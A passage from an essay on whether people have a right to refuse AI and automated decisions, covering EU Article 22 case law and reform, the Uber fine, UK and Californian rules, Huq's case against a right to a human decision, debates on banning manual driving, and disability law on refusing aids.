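Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know how the organisation reached it. The Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer as a poor credit risk. The customer asked how the assessment worked and received too little information to understand it.

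The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not use it. A detailed account of every computational step is also not enough unless it is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, a bank could tell the loan applicant that the system would have approved her if her monthly debt payments had been €200 lower.

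Companies can still claim trade secrecy, but they must give the disputed information to a data-protection authority or court, which decides by weighing the company's interest against the customer's. The Court also ruled out national laws that generally deny access to trade secrets.

The judgment makes human review more useful because the applicant can argue about her debt payments instead of just asking someone to look again, but it gives her no new way to refuse an automated decision.

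### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 followed complaints from France. According to the European Data Protection Board's case summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French Uber drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human-rights organisation. The French regulator passed the case to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

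The Dutch regulator found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts after flagging possible fraud or when customer ratings fell too low. If the ratings stayed low, the systems closed the accounts permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The regulator concluded that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions and had told drivers too little about how it made those decisions. The regulator fined the company €824,990,000.

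Gore-Langton (2026) reported the fine on 21 August in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, citing unnecessary detours to raise fares as an example of the suspected fraud. The article dates the events to 2020–2022, whereas the EDPB gives 2018–2022. The only larger GDPR fine was Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States.

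Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. According to Gore-Langton, Uber says that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that software alone no longer closes accounts permanently. This defence is mostly about Uber's current practices, and the regulator agrees that the violations have stopped, but the appeal concerns what happened before 2023. No court has yet given a final ruling on it.

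The case shows why the choice between a ban and a right to object matters. A driver locked out overnight has had no chance to opt out, and may not know whether a person or a program is responsible. Because Article 22 is a ban, the regulator could punish Uber for how it made the decisions without showing that each driver had first asked for a human. But the fine goes to the Dutch state, and drivers who want their lost earnings back have to claim compensation separately.

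EU legislators have since given platform workers a stronger rule. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this rule into national law. The rule has no exception for consent, presumably because a driver who depends on an app for a living can't easily refuse.

### The proposed change to Article 22

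In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as a limited permission, under which organisations "may" take solely automated decisions with significant effects only if one of the three existing exceptions applies.

Dropping the word "right" from Article 22 would change less than it seems to. The Court of Justice already reads the article as a ban on solely automated decisions, and a rule that permits them in only three cases still bans them in all others. The change to the contract exception matters more. A company could rely on the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", so a bank could use it even if it had loan officers who could make the decision. Under the proposed preamble, companies should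 choose the less intrusive of several equally effective methods, but this comparison covers only automated methods.

The proposal then went to the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments. In February 2026 the Council circulated a first revision, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* was more direct, describing the attempt to weaken the article as "no longer present".

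That judgment may have been premature. A later draft from May, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and sets out the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. But its preamble appears to keep the Commission's position that, for contracts, a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. A preamble cannot override the articles of an EU law, but courts use it to interpret them. If that passage stays in the final law, banks will have a good argument that the old test of necessity no longer applies.

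Ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), two weeks after a first attempt failed. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) lists the protection of trade secrets among Germany's red lines. Ambassadors had also discussed trade secrets in June, along with cookie settings and the reporting of security incidents (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL*, 2026). Article 22 was evidently not the governments' main disagreement. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

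The European Parliament has no position yet. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects Parliament to agree one in February 2027. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Council cannot start before Parliament has a position, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 target that its heads of government set in March. Campaigners are still trying to influence the outcome. The privacy group noyb graded the amendments in its *Ranking* and counted 248 from the centre-right EPP group alone that would weaken privacy. LDH, which had brought the Uber complaints, joined a coalition appeal to legislators on 19 November (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

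As of December 2026, the 2016 text of Article 22 is still the law. All the versions under consideration would keep some form of human review, but it is still undecided how easily a company could automate the first decision.

### The British design

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally take significant decisions by machine alone if they offer safeguards. Previously, the decision had to fit one of three exceptions.

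The safeguards in British law resemble those in the GDPR. An organisation must tell people about significant decisions it has taken about them without meaningful human involvement, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decisions. British law applies these duties to all such decisions, including those authorised by statute, for which the GDPR lets the legislature choose the safeguards.

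The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data. A lender that used health records in its system would need either explicit consent or both a legal or contractual basis and a substantial public interest. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, so a future government could widen or narrow the safeguards without a new Act.

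The British rule puts more of the burden on the individual than the EU's does. Under the EU's ban, a company that automates decisions without good grounds breaks the law even if no customer complains. In Britain, a company that sets up a proper appeals process has usually met its obligations, and the machine's decision stands for anyone who doesn't appeal. The British rule is simpler for companies, though, and applicants with straightforward cases may get quicker answers.

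### California's opt-out

California's rules on automated decisions, issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency, cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. They apply to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. The rules took effect in 2026, but businesses already using automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

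A business must notify people before it uses such a system on them and give them a way to opt out. The notice must also explain how the business will make the decision for people who opt out. If someone opts out before processing begins, the business may not use the system to process their data for that decision. If they opt out later, the business must stop the processing within 15 business days.

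As written, this is the clearest opt-out in any of these laws, but businesses don't have to offer it if they let people appeal the decision to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider what the person submits, and have authority to overturn the decision. Most businesses will probably find it cheaper to review only the decisions people appeal than to run a second, human process for everyone who asks, and so won't offer the opt-out.

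Employers may also refuse an opt-out for some decisions about hiring, pay and the allocation of work, if they use the system only for that purpose and it works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. They then do not have to offer a human appeal either.

The rules also apply only to technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a human who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Earlier drafts would have covered systems that played a large part in a human's decision, but the agency narrowed the definition.

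California lawmakers have addressed discipline and dismissal separately. A 2025 bill, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, but the governor vetoed it as too broad. SB 947, of September 2026, covers the same subject. Rules of this sort apply to particular kinds of decisions, whether or not the worker asks to opt out. That suits the workplace, where an employee may reasonably fear that asking for special treatment will count against them.

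### Other designs

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 comes closer to a right to object. When an automated decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to let the organisation decide solely by automated means. The law allows such decisions unless the person objects, so it protects only people who use this right.

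Since March 2024, people in South Korea have been able to refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, unless the decision is based on consent, a contract or a statute. After a refusal, the organisation must drop the decision or make it again with human involvement, unless it has a legitimate reason not to.

The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI Act let people appeal only adverse decisions, and offered human review only where it was technically feasible. The feasibility condition gives companies an incentive to design processes without a place for a human, since they could then argue that review is not feasible.

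### One loan under three sets of rules

The woman whose bank turned her down without anyone opening her file would have different rights in the EU, the UK and California, as set out below.

| Place | Before the decision | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| EU | She can refuse if the bank relies on her consent | She can demand an explanation and human intervention, put her case and contest the decision |
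| UK | She normally cannot refuse | She can demand information and human intervention, make representations and contest the decision |
| California, if the state's rules apply | She can opt out, unless the lender offers a human appeal | She can ask how the system reached its result, and appeal if the lender chose that option |
| California, ordinary consumer loan | She cannot refuse | She can get the main reasons under federal law and dispute errors in her credit report |

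In the EU, a loan applicant facing a fully automated decision should first ask which exception to the ban on such decisions the bank relies on. If it is consent, she can refuse at the start and ask for a loan officer. If the bank says its contract with her requires an automated decision, she cannot stop the system from running, but she can challenge whether the bank needed it. If no exception applies, a refusal is unlawful from the moment the bank sends it, and she can complain to the regulator even if she never objected. If the bank relied heavily on a credit agency's score, she also has rights against the agency.

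A newer EU law, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, gives her further rights. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, and member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If a lender's credit check involves automated processing, she can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision. These rights apply even if the check is only partly automated, so the lender cannot avoid them by having an employee glance at her file. The lender must also tell her about these rights when it turns her down.

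In the UK, the bank can run its system without getting her consent or showing that it needs to. She can object in advance only if the bank relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using her data. Her reasons must relate to her own situation, and the bank may carry on if it has compelling grounds. Otherwise she has to wait for the refusal and ask for a human to reconsider it. It is also less certain that an agency's score would count as a decision, because the SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit and does not bind British courts.

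California's rules list lending among the decisions they cover, but they won't apply to most people in her position. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, and that includes what people tell a bank when they apply for a personal loan. Federal credit law doesn't entitle her to a human decision, but it does require the bank to answer within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the bank refuses, it must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If it used a credit report, she can see the report and dispute mistakes in it.

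The federal privacy law covers only borrowing for personal, family or household purposes. If a borrower wanted the money for a business she runs herself, the state's rules could apply. The lender would then have to let her opt out or appeal to a human.

Wherever she lives, a human reviewer may look at her income and debts and refuse her again.

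## The case against a right to opt out

A human reviewer may repeat a machine's mistake, or replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Some critics of opt-outs think this would happen so often that a general right to a human decision would do more harm than good. Others apply similar reasoning to people's own actions, arguing that if automated cars drive more safely than people do, someone who insists on driving puts strangers in danger for little reason. Both arguments apply only where the AI system does its job better than a person would.

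### Four possible grounds

Huq makes the fullest version of the argument about decisions in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He considers only decisions by the state, such as those on bail and welfare, where the case for the right should be strongest because people can lose their freedom or income. He doesn't accept "dignity" or "autonomy" as a ground by itself, because each word has too many meanings. One survey of US Supreme Court opinions found five for "dignity". Instead he tests four more specific grounds: accuracy, the interest in taking part and giving reasons, the interest in individual treatment, and harm to others.

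Huq judges accuracy by how many errors a system makes across all its cases. American courts take much the same approach, trying to keep the risk of error acceptably low rather than promising each person a correct result. By that standard, he argues, machines usually do better than humans at tasks both can do, with fewer false alarms and fewer misses. A machine's errors may still fall more heavily on one race than another, which he considers a serious problem, but human decisions can have the same skew and more errors overall.

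Someone might want a hearing even if it wouldn't change the decision. Huq looks for a precedent for this in the American defendant's right to choose a lawyer or conduct their own defence. Most defendants use it to pick someone to speak for them, so he thinks it protects the choice of a representative more than personal involvement. He also doubts that a human decision is more respectful. An overworked official may rank a claimant in minutes, discuss their failings in front of others, or simply dislike them, and using a machine avoids all of this. He suspects that the wish for a human, once other complaints have been met, is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. A defendant who hopes for mercy has no better claim, because nobody has a right to mercy.

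Reasons also have a practical use. Catherine Taylor, who lost out on housing assistance, had information that the background check lacked. Huq takes her case seriously but thinks a general right of review is a poor way to prevent others like it. He imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the machine refused correctly and who appeal anyway. A reviewer can't reliably tell them from the Catherines. Each wrong reversal does harm. A defendant who should have stayed in custody may commit a violent crime, or a needier person may go without a benefit.

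Individual appeals could also make a biased system more unequal. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq discusses the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification whose organisers cancelled the 2020 exams and estimated the grades of 175,000 students partly from past data. He argues that wealthier families would be better placed to challenge low grades, and that students whose grades were too high would keep them.

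Huq adds that new facts often make no difference. If the law lists the facts that decide who gets a benefit, a claimant gains nothing by telling a reviewer about others. If the system overlooks a relevant fact, its designers should add it for everyone, and fixing cases one by one could delay that. He also notes that sentences varied more from judge to judge after the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005. The differences nearly doubled in some places, though he admits that disparity alone doesn't prove the sentences got worse.

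These objections are strongest against human review after a refusal. Only people who were refused ask for it, so a lenient reviewer's errors all go in their favour. Someone who chooses a human from the start also risks doing worse. If a loan applicant does that, she bears most of the extra risk of error, so the number of errors across all applicants is a weak reason to stop her. It is a stronger reason in bail cases, where a mistake in the defendant's favour may lead to someone else being injured.

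### Reasons, individuals and wider effects

A third possible ground for the right is that the state should give reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq replies that the state often gives no reasons. The US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explanation, and legislatures need not justify their statutes. He adds that the people who design a system have reasons for choosing its aims and data, although they choose them before any particular case arises. This reply seems weak where the state takes away someone's liberty or income, since its silence elsewhere doesn't show that it owes that person no reasons. His better point is that people can be given reasons without a human making the decision. European law already requires companies to explain automated credit assessments, and a machine can help produce the explanation.

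Some critics object that machines deny people individual treatment by judging them on the records of similar people. Huq notes that seat-belt and school vaccination laws also rely on statistics about whole populations. He sees no obvious objection to using such evidence for predictions, including those about bail and parole.

Blaming someone for a past act is different from predicting what they will do. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith about a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of the odds. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Punishing people on odds alone would not deter anyone, because keeping the law wouldn't change the odds against them. Huq accepts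 that this counts against some machine findings of guilt, but he thinks it doesn't support a general right, because governments mostly use these systems to predict and a machine can also take in evidence about the individual.

Machine decisions could also harm people beyond the case at hand. Huq lists several ways:

- Cheap decisions may tempt governments to use a power more often, as with drones that kill without a human operator.
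- Officials may trust the machine too much and stop checking it.
- Organisations that hold a lot of data may gain power over everyone else.
- The law may stop developing if judges no longer adapt it to new cases.

He sympathises with these worries but doubts that scattered individuals can deal with them by asking for a human. Privacy law has long relied on individual consent, and people give up their data for small immediate rewards. Regular audits would be a more direct check on careless officials, and breaking up concentrated power a more direct answer to large organisations.

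### A right to a better decision

Huq argues that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet normal industry standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. He would rather have auditors or an ombudsman enforce the right than rely on individual lawsuits. Under this right, the important question about Taylor is whether the system that judged her was flawed, and a single mistake isn't enough to show that it was.

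This may be little comfort to a person waiting for the repair. Psyche gives the example of Michigan, where software tagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of them were not. When humans worked with the software, about 44% of the accusations were false. Huq compares that to flipping a coin, and he is right that the state needed a better system. But anyone the software had wrongly accused would have had good reason to want a human involved until the system was repaired.

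Huq would still leave some decisions to people. He would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, a problem critics see in software that rates teachers. He also would not use them for decisions with a moral element, which include much of what civil and criminal courts do. Both limits reflect what machine learning could do in 2020, when *A Right to a Human Decision* came out, so they would change as the technology improves.

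The legal scholar Cary Coglianese endorsed the argument in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), and noted how fast the technology was moving. ChatGPT had passed the American bar exam the year before. Coglianese thinks the question is whether people or machines do the task better, in every case except perhaps those that involve a fundamental choice of values. He also doubts that people always prefer a human. eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers by machine, and customers who have used the tool are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. People who wait years for a government agency to decide their case might also welcome a machine.

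Coglianese expects that people may one day demand a right to have machines make decisions about them. This demand would follow if people have a right to the better decision, because a claimant assigned a careless official would have the same complaint as one assigned careless software.

### Whether the state owes people a human judge

Accuracy would matter less if people had a right to a human judge for some other reason. In a footnote, Huq admits that he may have no complete answer to one such argument, by the legal scholar T. R. S. Allan. Writing in 1998 about fair hearings, Allan held that taking part in a hearing lets people exercise moral responsibility as equal citizens, and that the law's moral claim to their allegiance depends on this. With two further steps about machines, the argument runs as follows:

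1. A court asks people to accept its judgment even when they lose, and even when it is wrong.
2. It may fairly ask this only if it has treated them as equal citizens.
3. Treating them as equal citizens means letting them answer the case against them before a fellow citizen, who then takes responsibility for the judgment.
4. A machine is not a fellow citizen and cannot take responsibility.
5. So the state owes people a human judge, even one who makes more mistakes.

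Huq says only that he isn't persuaded that a legitimate state must involve each person in this way. This disagreement is moral, so studies of error rates couldn't settle it. But his arguments about accuracy and appeals depend on facts about how well people and machines decide.

Existing practice gives Allan's side some support. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lets more guilty people go free to convict fewer innocent ones. Most people accept this even if it means more wrong verdicts in total. Huq himself thinks the American right to a jury would probably stop a machine from deciding guilt.

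The argument that a human judge treats people as equal citizens is most convincing when the state blames or imprisons someone. A person whose rent depends on a benefit may care much more about whether the decision is right than about who makes it. The argument doesn't apply to loan applicants, because a bank doesn't claim their allegiance. It also assumes that the judge listens, and an exhausted judge who decides in two minutes hardly treats anyone as an equal citizen.

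The number of extra mistakes a human judge makes must also matter. A small increase in wrongful convictions might be acceptable in exchange for a human hearing, but doubling them would be hard to defend to the people wrongly imprisoned. Giving each defendant a real opt-out would ease the problem, because those who preferred the machine could have it and those who valued a human hearing would accept the risk. Huq's argument about overall accuracy does not show that choosing the hearing would be unreasonable. But mistakes in a defendant's favour would still harm other people.

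### Drunk robots

Most people who want to drive themselves only want others to leave them alone, and the main argument against them is that they endanger people who never agreed to it. Robert Sparrow, who objected to the God Machine because it would dominate people, takes the machine's side here. In 2017 he and Mark Howard argued that once automated cars are safer than human-driven ones, a person at the wheel will be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". The argument has five steps:

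1. People may risk their own lives, but have at most a weak right to put risk on others who haven't consented.
2. Society tolerates the risk of ordinary driving because people need to travel and have had no safer way to get the same benefits.
3. Once automated cars are safer for third parties, a person who takes the wheel adds a risk that nobody needs to run.
4. Adding such a risk is wrong for the same reason that drunk driving is wrong.
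5. The law may forbid wrongs of this kind, so it should forbid manual driving on public roads.

Sparrow and Howard apply the same standard to automated cars. They think it is unethical to sell these cars until they are safer than human drivers.

Sparrow and Howard also question which drivers an automated car should be compared with. A small share of drivers, many of them young or reckless, cause most road deaths. An automated car could therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most. A careful driver who switched to it would take on extra risk so that others could be safer. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close the gap between the average driver and the best one quickly. If engineers don't, a ban on human driving would be unfair to careful drivers, which is easy to miss when human driving is compared to drunk driving.

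### When driving becomes wrong

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2024), make the argument more exact by setting four conditions. Automated cars must be as easy to buy as ordinary ones, cost about the same, get people around as well and as reliably, and pose less risk of death and injury to others. They consider only cars that need no human attention.

These are factual questions, and Bhargava and Berkey argue only briefly that the answers are likely to be yes. Their moral premise is that nobody may use a means that puts a significantly higher risk of death or injury on others than an alternative that is equally available and about as effective and cheap. They would count even a 5 or 10% increase in risk as significant when a large population bears it.

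Bhargava and Berkey defend this premise by explaining why drunk driving is wrong. They argue that it puts much more risk on others than driving sober does, and that the driver can avoid it while giving up little. A drinker may have to find a sober friend or wait several hours. A passenger in an automated car gives up even less, because the car goes when and where they want. Their point is that someone who chooses to drive instead has so little reason to add the risk. They don't claim that a sober driver is as dangerous, compared with an automated car, as a drunk driver is compared with a sober one.

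Some drivers would lose the pleasure of driving. Bhargava and Berkey consider this a modest loss, and point out that drunk drivers would also lose a pleasure if they gave up drinking. People who enjoy driving could still do it on a private road or a racetrack. Bhargava and Berkey would also accept cars with both manual and autonomous modes, but they think it would be wrong to use manual mode on a public road merely for fun, and that manufacturers shouldn't offer it for that purpose.

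The principle has limits. Bhargava and Berkey don't think it obliges people to take the bus, which is often slower and less convenient. Someone who already owns an ordinary car may keep driving it if switching would cost them much more. They also allow people to consider their own safety, so the argument applies fully only if the automated car is no more dangerous for the person inside it. This answers the careful driver's complaint, but it also exempts careful drivers until automated cars are as safe as their own driving.

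It also has little to say against the wheelchair user's override, except where the chair could hurt other people.

### From a moral duty to a ban

A government can think an act wrong without making it illegal, so the case for a ban needs a further argument. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (Verdict, 2016), the legal scholar Michael Dorf bases his on the number of lives at stake. He concedes that some people will want to drive for fun or out of nostalgia, and that others will be frightened of automated cars, as some people are of flying, and would suffer from having to use them. He also concedes that American law often lets people take risks that experts think foolish, and doesn't make everyone buy the safest car on the market. But the legal standard for "safe enough" changes with technology. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, and nobody now thinks drivers should be free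 to do without them. Dorf concludes that a claim to a right to drive oneself will one day sound as implausible as a claim to a right to drive drunk.

In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) would ban manual driving from regular traffic if automated cars become significantly safer. Such a ban would leave room for manual driving elsewhere, and they end with a proposal to reconcile it with many people's fondness for driving. They argue that the risks of traffic are large enough to matter morally, because people don't accept risks of this size without some form of compensation.

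Bhargava and Berkey would first end the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads. Poorer people could keep driving used ones for some time, and governments could speed up the change by offering tax credits or buying back old cars. They compare this ban to compulsory vaccination. An unvaccinated person can infect others and also weakens the herd immunity that protects people who can't have the vaccine. For very contagious diseases, herd immunity requires more than 90 to 95% of the population to be vaccinated.

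Automated cars may have a similar threshold effect, because they can coordinate with one another but not with human drivers. Bhargava and Berkey cite an estimate that automated cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. That is 110 lives per percentage point at 10% and about 240 at 90%. A person who insists on driving would then reduce the benefit everyone else gets from switching.

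Some supporters of a ban on selling human-driven cars think the case for it is stronger than the case for vaccination in two ways. A vaccine goes into a person's body, while the ban doesn't interfere with anyone's body. They also argue that a vaccine has small risks of its own, whereas an automated car only reduces risks that drivers already run. The point about bodies is convincing, but the one about risk is less so, because a software fault or a successful hack could affect thousands of cars at once, and human drivers don't fail together.

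The comparison with vaccines also leaves out power, because a vaccine gives nobody control over the patient afterwards. If every car took its route from software that a company or government could change remotely, whoever controlled the software could decide who travels and where. Sparrow's own argument about domination applies here, though limits on remote control might be enough to address it.

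### Whether drivers violate anyone's rights

A libertarian critic replied to these proposals in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2022. The critic starts from a strict reading of Mill's harm principle, under which the state may forbid an act only if it violates another person's rights. On this view, choosing to drive violates nobody's rights, so the state may not forbid it. The critic accepts that people might have a moral duty to use automated cars and objects only to forcing them to.

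The obvious argument against a right to opt out is that other people have a right not to face needless risks. The critic replies that nobody can have a right against every needless risk. Jogging on the pavement wrongs no one, even though the jogger might knock over a pedestrian and could have used a treadmill at home. So the right must cover only risks above some threshold. The critic argues that ordinary driving falls below it, using the example of someone who drives for fun when they could have watched television.

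Suppose that on a certain trip an automated car imposes 2 units of risk on other people, a sober driver imposes 10, and a drunk driver imposes 50. These numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Choice | Safer alternative | Extra risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Driving for fun | Staying at home | 10 |
| Driving to work | Taking an automated car | 8 |
| Driving to work drunk | Driving to work sober | 40 |

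Driving yourself to work instead of taking an automated car adds less risk than driving for fun instead of staying home. This will remain true unless automated cars pose no risk at all, in which case the two add the same risk. The critic concludes that if driving for fun violates nobody's rights, neither does driving to work. Drunk driving adds far more risk, so the law can forbid it without forbidding sober driving.

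The arithmetic is right, but the critic also wants to keep laws that require turn-signal lights, and those laws are hard to reconcile with the argument. The reply is that signalling by hand adds significantly more risk than choosing to drive. For that to be true on the numbers above, hand signalling would have to raise a sober driver's risk from 10 to more than 18, which is hard to believe because it affects only some kinds of crash. A more natural defence of the law is that signal lights are cheap and save lives, which is also the argument for automated cars.

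Bhargava and Berkey accept that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong already, and say that current attitudes don't take the risk seriously enough. Many people will find it hard to believe that a Sunday drive wrongs anyone. So both sides have to give up something that seems obvious. The choice between them depends on whether even a small risk needs a moral justification when avoiding it is easy. Bhargava and Berkey think it does, while the critic thinks a small enough risk needs none.

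Their view seems closer to traffic law, which regularly forbids small risks that are easy to avoid, such as driving at night without lights on an almost empty road. But the critic is right that their principle, applied consistently, would cover much more than driving.

### A right to drive

Defenders of driving can also try to show directly that people have a right to drive. In *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, Kranak (2020) tries to derive this right from rights that people already accept, such as freedom of movement, and concludes that the attempt fails. An automated car takes people wherever they want to go, so no longer driving need not limit their movement. A defence based on consequences succeeds in justifying letting people drive. However, Kranak considers the danger to others and the damage to property serious enough to confine the right to non-public roads,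 which is close to what supporters of a ban already allow.

Some drivers have campaigned for a right to drive. According to UnHerd (2019), the rally driver and writer Alex Roy founded the Human Driving Association in early 2018 after reading a set of principles by Robin Chase, a former head of the car-sharing company Zipcar. Chase wanted fleets of automated vehicles to fill dense cities. Roy answered in The Drive's *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto* with twelve principles of his own, which demand a steering wheel in every vehicle and a constitutional amendment creating a right to drive.

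The manifesto also calls driving "a privilege, not a right", which need not contradict the amendment. In Hohfeld's terms, Roy wants stricter licensing and regular retesting to take the privilege away from bad drivers, and wants the amendment to give everyone else an immunity.

Roy also disputes the facts behind a ban. He wrote in 2018 that there was little evidence that automated cars were safer than people, and that nobody had defined "safer". If he was right, that was a reason to wait for better data, but it can't support a permanent right, because it no longer applies once the data arrive. His claim that freedom should come first even if the machines prove safer is a moral one, and he gives little argument for it.

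Roy's most useful idea is a car that drives itself when its owner wants and, when the owner takes the wheel, "won't let us harm anyone else". The Drive calls the second mode "parallel" automation, which lets the driver steer but stops dangerous mistakes, and distinguishes it from "series" automation, which takes over from the driver for a while. If engineers could make such a car as safe for other people as a fully automated one, driving it would add no needless risk, and Bhargava and Berkey's principle would give no reason to forbid it.

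The same manifesto requires every vehicle to be able to run without a communications network, which would reduce the danger of remote control. But Roy's driver still gives up some control, because parallel automation is AI that blocks the driver's actions, and a driver who could always override it could still hit someone. So even the campaigners for human driving aren't asking for a general right to refuse AI control. They want to drive, but they accept a machine that stops them when they are about to hurt someone else.

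## The case for a limited right, and what disability law adds

A third position is that people may refuse AI control when the risk of refusing is their own, but not when refusing would put others at serious, demonstrated risk. A driver who wants to steer, but accepts a machine that stops them from hitting someone, already holds most of this position. It keeps both Waldron's right to choose badly and Mill's limit on that right.

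The position depends on how well it defines "serious" and "demonstrated". Philosophers have worked mostly on "serious". American disability law has had to address both terms, because it governs when a person may refuse help that others think they need and when others may exclude that person as dangerous.

### Fair exchanges of risk

If people have a right not to be harmed by others, they also seem to have a right not to be put at risk of harm. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, finds this plausible at first glance but rejects an unqualified version of the right, because people would violate it by carrying hot coffee through a train or going out with a cold. So a limited right to opt out of AI control can't lapse whenever a refusal puts someone else at slightly more risk.

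The limited right depends on a moral distinction between exposing yourself to a serious danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to the same danger for the same advantage. One alternative is to add up the expected benefits and harms of each act and permit the one with the best total, but *Risk Ethics* points out that this method makes no such distinction. It would judge a wheelchair user who risks their own wrist at a kerb to be acting exactly as badly as one who risks a stranger's.

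The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk. Other people may override this right only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, drivers endanger a pedestrian, but she also gets ambulances, deliveries and lifts from the same system, and may drive too. A factory that poisons one village to enrich the rest of the country fails the condition if the villagers get nothing from it, however large the total gain.

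This explains why the coffee and the cold are acceptable, since everyone does such things and gains from being allowed to. It also suggests why the answer for manual driving could change. If automated cars offered the same journeys at less risk, a pedestrian would gain little from letting her neighbour drive manually, except the option of doing so herself.

The word "equitable" matters most for disabled people. People on foot bump into each other, drag suitcases and run for trains. If they are allowed to impose those risks on others, a fair system lets wheelchair users impose similar ones. A rule that a wheelchair must never touch anybody would require its user to meet a standard that no pedestrian meets.

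McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, adds another possibility. Some risks require the consent of the person exposed and others don't, but in at least some cases whoever imposes the risk owes compensation if it leads to harm. A government could therefore let people refuse an AI system on condition that they carry insurance. Compensation would work reasonably well for minor damage, such as scraped paint, but badly for deaths.

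Hansson's condition leaves open exactly how to weigh one person's advantages against another's, and the risk estimates themselves may be wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that for non-experts, the possibility of expert error may be a dominant part of the risk. If a manufacturer tells a wheelchair user that its software is safer, the user has to allow for the chance that the manufacturer is mistaken. That is a reason to insist that a risk be demonstrated before anyone loses the power to refuse.

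### Turning down help

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 bans discrimination by employers, public bodies and businesses open to the public. It requires reasonable accommodations, meaning changes that let a disabled person take part, such as a ramp or different working hours. But under section 12201(d) of the U.S. Code (2021), nothing in the Act requires a disabled person to accept an accommodation, aid or service "which such individual chooses not to accept."

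Software that stops or steers a wheelchair is plausibly an aid of this kind. A museum could not cite the ADA as its reason for making a visitor switch on collision avoidance. But the section governs only how this Act is interpreted. In Hohfeld's terms, the ADA creates no duty to accept the aid, though another law or a contract might.

Refusing can also put a worker's job at risk. The employment regulation, as reproduced by ILRU, a disability-research centre in Texas, lets a worker reject an accommodation. But a worker who then can't perform the essential functions of the job no longer counts as qualified for it. Suppose a warehouse offers a forklift driver with poor sight a system that brakes before collisions. He can decline it and keep driving if he can drive safely without it. If he can't, the employer may take him off the forklift.

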